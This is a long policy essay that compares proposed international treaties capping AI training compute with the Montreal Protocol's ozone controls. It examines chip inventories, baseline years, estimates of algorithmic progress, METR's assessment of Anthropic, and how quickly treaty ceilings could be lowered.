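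Scher and colleagues argue that the inventory is necessary even if new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is persuasive if a single training run can cause the harm. They think governments can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Under their assumptions about training speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

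Poor records of old stock also make new violations harder to spot. According to *Unfinished business*, uncertainty about the size of CFC banks limits scientists' ability to estimate illegal production. A compute treaty without an inventory would probably have the same problem, since a government caught with extra chips could claim it had bought them before the treaty began.

### Weighting for better algorithms

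A country's allowance could be measured in effective compute instead of FLOP, with an efficiency factor serving as the equivalent of a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. But a chemical's ozone-depleting potential stays the same over time, so when chemists correct their figure for it, a government can recalculate its baseline and its current consumption together. The same is true of the global warming potentials in newer parts of the treaty, which compare a gas's warming effect with that of carbon dioxide. Under the treaty text published by the UK government (2024), the parties can adjust those too.

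An efficiency factor would rise after the baseline year while the baseline stayed fixed. In the earlier example, the country has a baseline of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the factor is 1 in the baseline year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the factor is 9 two years later, and a simple freeze would let the country use only 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency instead doubles every nine months, the factor is about 6.3 and the allowance is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers have published both estimates for language models. The choice between them changes the allowance by about 40 per cent, so governments would have a reason to favour whichever estimate suited them.

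A single factor would also be wrong for most developers. CFC-12 is the same chemical in every factory, but AI companies use different methods and keep their best ones secret. A factor based on published research would be too low for a company with better private methods and too high for one that had fallen behind. If each company had its own factor, the most efficient companies would have the smallest allowances and the strongest reason to hide what they knew. No draft treaty appears to have solved this problem. A technical body could instead set a ceiling in plain FLOP and lower it from time to time. This would not require a separate factor for each developer, though the body would still have to estimate average progress.

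### Choosing the baseline year

A baseline rewards whoever used the most in the past. Under the 1987 treaty, a country that had used twice as many CFCs as its neighbour in 1986 could keep using twice as many at every step until the phase-out. The same rule for compute would give the largest permanent allowances to the few countries with large AI industries.

The choice of baseline year would matter far more for AI than it did for CFCs. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If a country's total compute grew at that rate, setting its baseline two years later would multiply its allowance by 16 to 25. Even after a 50 per cent cut, the country could use 8 to 12.5 times as much compute as it did in the earlier year.

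A baseline in the future also gives countries a reason to build up before it arrives. The 1987 negotiators avoided this by choosing a year that was already over, apart from the exception for factories already under way. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. This time they chose future years for China and most other developing countries, whose baseline was based on average use in 2020 to 2022.

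According to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), some Chinese manufacturers sped up the construction of HFC plants so that they could produce during the baseline years and compete for larger quotas later. In 2019 alone, China's annual capacity for three common HFCs grew by 170,000 tonnes. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported that China stopped new capacity for five HFCs from January 2022, two years before the treaty required a freeze. By then two of the three baseline years had passed, and plants that already had environmental approval could still expand.

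China's HFC consumption in 2023 was equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85 per cent of its baseline, according to EIA's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Even after its first cut, of 10 per cent, in 2029, China will be allowed to use 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. The build-up explains only part of this spare allowance, because the baseline formula also added an allowance for older chemicals, and demand for air conditioning was growing anyway.

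With AI, a build-up could undermine the treaty as well as waste resources. Before a freeze on chip purchases, countries would rush to buy chips that would keep working after the freeze began. Before a freeze on yearly training compute, they might run pointless training just to raise their totals. If the baseline were the largest single run in some future year, every leading country would have a reason to train the biggest model it could, which is what the treaty would be trying to prevent.

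A baseline set in a past year removes these incentives, but governments would need records to calculate it. They could reconstruct chip purchases from sales and customs data. Past training compute would be harder to reconstruct, because few governments have ever required companies to report it. This is another reason to count chips rather than training compute if a treaty uses national baselines.

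### Terms for countries with little compute

The Montreal Protocol made baselines less unfair to developing countries by using later years for them. UNEP's *Article 5* covers developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person. They could delay each control by ten years, and their baseline for these chemicals was either their average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Poor countries could therefore increase their use for a time, but only up to a limit. The treaty also links their ability to comply to financial aid and technology transfer.

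The Kigali Amendment has more elaborate terms. UNEP's *Annex F* divides developing countries into two groups, and the second consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states. Five former Soviet countries also have slightly different terms from those of other developed countries.

| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
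| Baseline | Average HFC use in 2011–2013, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | Average HFC use in 2020–2022, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | Average HFC use in 2024–2026, plus 65% of HCFC baseline |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Last cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

The added percentage gives a larger allowance to countries still replacing HCFCs with HFCs. Suppose a developing country's average HFC use is equivalent to 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its HCFC baseline is 60 million. Its HFC baseline would be 40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79 million tonnes, almost twice its average use. A developed country with the same figures would get 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 49 million.

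The freeze dates took hard bargaining. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, reported from Kigali that developed countries were pressing developing ones to accept a freeze between 2020 and 2022. It described early funding and an exemption for hot climates as lures meant to isolate the countries that wanted a later freeze.

Equivalent terms for compute would be hard to design. Suppose a country used 10²³ FLOP for training in the year when the leading country used 10²⁷. If that year were the baseline for both, the first country's whole national allowance would be a tenth of a single run at MIRI's ceiling, and few governments would sign on those terms. But Kigali's solution, a baseline nine years later, would make the allowance too large. If the country's training compute grew fourfold a year, its baseline would be about 260,000 times higher by then, or 26 times the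 leader's. Such growth might not last for nine years, but even a three-year delay would multiply the allowance by 64.

The 65 per cent supplement has no obvious counterpart either, since countries with little AI compute are not giving up an older controlled technology. An allowance per person, like the 0.3 kilograms for CFCs, would be simpler. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per person, a country of 50 million people could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year and a country of 1.4 billion could use 1.4 × 10²⁶. The larger country could use its whole allowance for one run 140 times the size of MIRI's ceiling. Foreign companies might also move their training to countries with large allowances. An exemption for small users of CFCs did limited harm because they used small amounts, but a small user of compute could in principle train one very large model.

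A uniform ceiling on single runs would therefore have to apply to poor countries from the start. It would also be better for them than national baselines in one respect, because anyone who could afford the roughly $1 million for a run at 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as large as an American company's new ones. Scher and colleagues offer access to chips as a reason to join. Sales between members would normally be approved and sales to non-members refused.

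One clause in their draft would bring back the advantage of past heavy users. The United States and China, as the first members of the draft's governing council, could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The draft does not specify how countries would share the permitted output. If replacing old chips took priority, most of the new chips would go to the countries that already had the most.

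## How fast the dangerous amount of compute falls

The threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues collected test results from about 200 papers for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and ran 25 evaluations themselves. For 231 of the models, they had all the data the analysis required: a publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and a perplexity score on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, which researchers have used for years.

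An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss from its parameters and data. Ho and colleagues added a term that makes every parameter and every token count for more as time passes:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. The constants a and b, chosen to best fit the 231 models, are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and of data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If a + b is 0.99, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 0.7 years.

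The study's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but their range was 1.5 to 17.6 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review by the study's first author, Anson Ho, reports that a later recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

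The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better algorithms and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss. The formula also cannot separate better algorithms from better data. The average rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the nine years to 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data with even a 10,000-fold gain. They caution that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one. Added compute contributed more than better algorithms, accounting for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance.

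The 7.2-fold gain that MIRI's draft cites for the transformer comes from the same data. Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and calculated how much more compute the others would have needed to perform as well. The true gain could be anywhere from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold.

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. A forbidden run therefore gets cheaper but still takes the same amount of computation, so a ceiling set in FLOP does not reflect the gain.

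### Estimates since 2025

Newer estimates fall both above and below the threefold figure. The fastest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it.

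He took scores from an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, on an average weighted by his confidence in each line. The rate varies widely by score. It was about twofold a year for a score of 50 and about 30,000-fold for a score of 45, though the second figure is based on six models released within seven months.

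A critic replied that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two models known for using a lot of compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16, the weighted average dropped to 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. The critic, who had called threefold too low for catch-up, made a forecast for one capability level that implied a 13-fold fall by September 2026.

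*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, places models on a common capability scale. It measures progress both by the fall in compute needed for a given capability, as Scher did, and by the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. Its main statistical estimate of progress is sixfold a year, while a simpler regression gives 20-fold and direct comparison of models gives about tenfold.

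Other evidence suggests a rate closer to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its finding that, among openly available models and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms lower the price about threefold a year. It lists this alongside the 2024 study's figure and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but the price study measures the cost of running a model, while the 2024 study measures the compute used to train one.

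The slowest estimated decline comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025), which trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

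The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 compute budgets and found a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, both of which help large runs more than small ones, accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, they found less than a 100-fold gain over the whole period.

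| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law fitted to 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3×; later 1.5×–64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | None given |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a benchmark score, less hardware gains | 3× | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Statistical model of many benchmarks | 6× | 2×–50× |
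| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Least compute for a given capability | 10× | 2×–400× |
| Scher | Least compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | 2×–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI review | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2×–50× |

In his review, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and makes clear that his guess of tenfold yearly progress is very uncertain. He doubts that algorithms alone could produce that rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the later model's methods would have to be roughly a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, on which AI companies now spend billions of dollars. A policy that restricts research on algorithms could miss this work, because selecting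 and cleaning data may look like ordinary business.

The slow estimate also has weaknesses. The largest LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The team also left out post-training and relied on other people's estimates for data.

Which of these figures a treaty should use depends partly on which models already exist. Catch-up is fast because a developer can learn from a stronger model, copy published methods, and know that the goal is reachable. The high rates are therefore the better guide to how soon a small developer could match a model that a large laboratory has already built. If nobody has built a dangerous system, developers have no such model to copy, and the slower rate of progress at the frontier is more relevant.

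If the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, a compute ceiling would also slow the progress that makes it less effective. Gundlach and colleagues name regulation among the limits on compute that could slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's survey, which found that the most important past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Ho observes, however, that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than larger training runs do.

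### When progress comes in jumps

Every rate in the table is an average, and averages describe sudden progress poorly. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

If ordinary improvements double efficiency every year, and one discovery in five years matches the transformer's 7.2-fold gain, the total gain after five years is 2⁵ × 7.2, or about 230-fold, an average of about threefold a year. The next table shows the compute needed to match a run that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, depending on when the discovery comes.

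| End of year | Steady threefold progress | Discovery in year 1 | Discovery in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6.9 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

The three columns match after five years but differ widely before then. A forecaster who relied on the average would overestimate the compute needed after one year by a factor of almost five if the discovery came early, and underestimate the amount needed after four years by a factor of five if it came late.

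Estimates based on short periods can be just as misleading. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho uses this example to show how wrong a trend based on two data points can be.

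A jump may also be hard to recognise when it happens, because an improvement that helps large runs most will look modest in a small experiment. Its discoverer may not know how much it helps until somebody pays for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues also identify a measurement problem, using a series of ever larger transformers that all share the same recent refinement. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63 per cent a year compared with the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it does not grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A technical body could thus report rapid progress or none from the same evidence, depending on which old model it chose as its reference.

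The clearest recent jump came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's research, rates them as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared them with other models on four capability measures. On three of these, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

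*Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the company's Opus 4.6. A larger training run may explain part of that improvement. If so, the compute needed for a given capability fell by less than the improvement suggests.

### Capability that training compute misses

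Reasoning models also show that a model can improve without a larger training run. Ho and Arden Berg estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. Part of the compute has moved to inference, because these models produce far more text for each answer. Their training compute therefore understates what their owners can do with them.

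Whether the extra inference cost offers any protection depends on the task. The critic of Scher's estimate argued that catch-up should include everything a developer pays for a result, and that counting only training makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are. That is a fair objection for commercial work. But the critic also accepted that today's tasks cost so little to run that the price of inference would hardly matter if any of them were catastrophic.

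Post-training is harder to measure than pre-training because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. None of the yearly rates above fully captures its gains, and the 2024 study deliberately excludes them. The older threefold figure may therefore be too low for current models, which is why Ho's own guess is higher.

The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT language model with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual count makes this a gain of more than 30-fold, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT. The EU's rules also count compute used to generate training data, which would add the compute used to produce the larger model's outputs. That amount is probably small compared with the compute used to train the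 larger model.

According to Epoch AI's review, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not let a developer go beyond them with the same compute, because the small model needs a stronger one to learn from. If the most capable model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation might reproduce most of its capabilities with 10²⁴, but it would not by itself produce the equivalent of a 10²⁶ run. Distillation would therefore weaken a compute ceiling much less if the ceiling came into force before anyone had trained a dangerous model.

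### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates rely mainly on public models, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's private data. METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

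METR concluded that, since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

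*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in AI progress and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

These findings concern capability gained per year, but a falling ceiling depends on how much compute a given capability requires. We can convert one to the other if we assume that the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by the same factor. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, doubling the pace of progress turned ninefold yearly growth in effective compute into 81-fold. If training compute still grows only threefold a year, efficiency must be growing 27-fold.

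The result depends heavily on the first number. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives about 7-fold, and with the extremes of 1.1 and 2.9 it gives 3.7-fold and 195-fold. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that efficiency is improving faster than it was, but weak evidence about the rate. The assessment also covers a company with private methods and many chips. If large runs benefit most from new algorithms, a small developer may have gained much less.

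The cause of the acceleration is disputed, and it affects what to expect next. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that each company's pace of progress had roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this reading, the acceleration METR observed came from reasoning training reaching Anthropic late, and progress could continue at the faster pace without speeding up again.

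Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute used in any one model's training run. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. If AI assistance doubled the researchers' output and nothing else changed, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would also require doubling experimental compute. After accounting for growth in experimental compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that rules restricting research compute look more attractive. A ceiling on single training runs would not restrict most of these experiments, but a limit on a country's total compute would.

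### The unknown starting point

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous training run takes now, so nobody can use the rate of fall to predict when a run of a given size will become dangerous. All the studies above measure the compute needed to match a benchmark score or an earlier model's loss, and none of those models has caused a catastrophe.

Researchers have suggested ways to connect a model's loss with its real abilities. One is to estimate how low the loss must be before the model's text is indistinguishable from a person's. Another is to find benchmarks whose scores track compute closely, although MIRI warns that matching a benchmark to real-world ability is notoriously difficult. With either method, someone would still have to decide which level of ability is catastrophic, and neither has produced a FLOP figure that treaty drafters could use.

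Safety assessments give some evidence of a lower bound on the dangerous amount of compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low. If that judgement is right, the dangerous amount of compute with the methods of that time was probably more than those models used. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. New methods can also make the lower bound out of date within months.

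The next table shows how much the starting amount of compute matters. It gives the years until a dangerous system needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in both draft treaties, for three invented starting amounts and four of the rates above.

| Dangerous amount today | At 2.1× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 12.4 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
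| 10³⁰ FLOP | 18.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The answers range from a year and a half to more than 18 years. Better data could narrow the range across each row. Current estimates vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes some as low as 3-fold a year and others as high as 60-fold. The range down each column is harder to reduce, because the most direct way to learn how much compute a catastrophic system needs is to build one.

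There may be no starting amount. Present methods may be unable to produce a superintelligence with any amount of compute, and a single discovery may suddenly make it possible. In that case there would be no gradual decline to track before the discovery, and the first dangerous run might already be below the ceiling.

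## Whether a treaty schedule can keep pace

Nobody can say in advance how much compute will be dangerous, so the parties to a treaty would have to revise its ceiling as evidence came in. The Montreal Protocol allows such revisions, and in its first four years in force the parties used that power twice, first to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a phase-out and then to bring the phase-out forward. Some draft AI treaties propose quicker procedures, but delay would do more harm than it did with CFCs because better algorithms allow more capable AI to be built under the same compute ceiling.

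### Adjustments and amendments

The ozone treaty's quick procedure is the adjustment, which changes the size or timing of cuts in substances that the treaty already controls. It can also correct their ozone-depleting potentials. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* covers the first of its steps and UNEP's current text of Article 2 covers the rest:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects and the technical and economic options. The parties must assess their controls on this basis at least every four years, and they convene the panels at least a year beforehand.
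2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its official records, notifies the parties. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it, unless the decision sets another date. No country has to ratify it.

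UNEP's text of the original 1987 article required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. Countries that together used more than half could therefore block any change.

The parties must amend the Protocol to control a new substance. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, an amendment needs six months' notice and can pass by a two-thirds vote, but governments must then ratify it. It normally enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the parties ratify it, and it binds only the countries that accept it.

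The London meeting of June 1990 used both procedures, so their speeds can be compared. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, the lawyers drafting the changes had divided them into an amendment for ratification and a set of adjustments in the form of a decision. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect 17 months later, on 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/10* records that many parties had still not ratified the London and Copenhagen amendments in 1997.

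Adjustments and amendments are easy to confuse. The parties set the 2000 deadline for CFCs by adjustment, but *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a US government summary, attributes it to the London Amendment.

### How the CFC schedule tightened

The next table compares the original limits on CFC consumption in developed countries with the limits set in London (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1990) and Copenhagen (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1992). The figures are shares of each country's 1986 level.

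| Year | 1987 schedule | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100%, then 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London revision loosened one step of the schedule by removing the cut to 80 per cent, so its limit for the 18 months from July 1993 was higher than the one it replaced. Its limit of 150 per cent covers the 18 months from July 1991 to December 1992, so the yearly rate was still 100 per cent. That 18-month period moved the treaty's accounts onto calendar years.

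The 1987 schedule would have let a country consume a total of 5.25 times its 1986 amount from 1993 to 1999. The London revision reduced that to 3.45 times, and the Copenhagen revision reduced it to 1.5 times, with an exception for uses that the parties agreed were essential. The 1987 treaty had only frozen halons, but the London revision required a phase-out by 2000, and the Copenhagen revision moved the deadline to 1994.

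Both decisions followed new scientific findings. The expert panels published major assessments in 1989 and 1991, according to *Assessment Panels*, and the London decision required a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported that news of faster ozone loss spurred the Copenhagen meeting to act. In January 1992, ozone over northern Europe had fallen to 20 per cent below normal.

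The parties could proceed at this pace because each tonne of CFCs stayed equally harmful while they negotiated. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least 16 months. If each tonne had become three times as harmful every year, much as better algorithms make the same amount of compute more capable, the harm per tonne would have risen 4.3-fold in that time. A cut to 25 per cent would not quite have offset the increase since the proposal. Between two assessments four years apart, the harm per tonne would have risen 81-fold.

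### Who could lower an AI ceiling

Miotti and Wasil's draft provides for a yearly review of the ceiling, starting one year after the treaty takes effect. Its articles on revising the ceiling have no voting rule and no period after which a new figure becomes binding. International law normally binds a state only to what it has accepted, so each cut might need the consent of every government.

Both versions of the MIRI draft let the director-general, who heads the technical staff, change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Under the same condition, the director-general can change the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it.

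The versions differ on the council's membership and voting rules. In the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. If they don't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six countries could make a cut permanent for everyone, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

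| Procedure | Who decides | Vote | Speed | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | All parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | Six months' notice, then usually six months after notification | The existing schedule of cuts continues |
| Miotti and Wasil | Yearly conference, later an agency | Not specified | Yearly review | The ceiling stays where it is |
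| Scher and colleagues | Director, then the United States and China | Both must approve | At once, for 30 days | The old ceiling returns |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Director, then a council of 15 | Majority | At once, for 30 days | The majority decides; a tie restores the old ceiling |

Scher and colleagues keep the council small because fewer governments can decide faster. They add that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. A veto can stop a proposal to raise the ceiling, but it can also stop a proposal to lower it. Because algorithmic progress will loosen the limit anyway, a government that wants it looser only has to block each cut. A developer planning a large run could likewise wait out an emergency cut, because one friendly government could restore the old ceiling after a month.

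Majority voting removes that obstacle, but the decisions would be hard to enforce. Six votes would not make a nuclear power shut down a data centre. An outvoted United States or China could give 12 months' notice and leave, or stay and comply selectively. A decision that both accept is more likely to hold, even if it takes longer to reach.

The ozone treaty's double-majority voting rule gives no country a veto and prevents developing and developed countries from outvoting each other, but it would be hard to apply to a compute treaty. If the treaty divided its members into those with many AI chips and those with few, and the first group consisted of the United States and China, a majority of that group would require both countries, so either could block a decision. The 1987 rule, which weighted votes by consumption, would give a veto to any country that held more than half of the controlled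 chips. For a double majority to work, the first group would need to include more countries with substantial compute.

Lowering the ceiling also addresses only progress within existing approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues expect that a new approach that needed few specialised chips would probably require amending the agreement. Under their draft, the United States and China could agree an amendment that bound every other party, while the others could only make recommendations. *A Tentative Draft* would allow the ceiling to be lowered within a day, but a single country could block an amendment, so the treaty might never be changed to cover an AI method that made the ceiling irrelevant.

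### The arithmetic at threefold progress

The calculations that follow assume that algorithms make each FLOP three times as effective every year, the central estimate from the 2024 study of language models. The time that progress takes to cancel a cut is then:

t = ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ ln 3

Here r is the share of the old ceiling that remains after the cut, and t is in years. For a 50 per cent cut, t is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.63 years (about 7.6 months). Applied to compute, the 1987 treaty's first cut in CFCs, to 80 per cent, would last less than two and a half months, and London's cut to 15 per cent about 21 months.

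The whole 1987 schedule would do no better. It allowed nine years between the freeze and the 50 per cent cut, during which threefold annual progress would make each FLOP 19,683 times as effective. When a compute ceiling fell by half, the largest legal run would have almost 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest one at the freeze.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall by a factor of three every year to hold effective compute steady, reaching about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. The next table shows what that would mean for enforcement. The third column gives the number of H100s that could complete a run at the ceiling in 30 days. The last column gives the largest cluster that would still need two years, which is 16 H100s at the start.

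| Years after the start | Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day run | H100s for a two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 390 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 130 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 43 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 14 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.8 | 0.2 |
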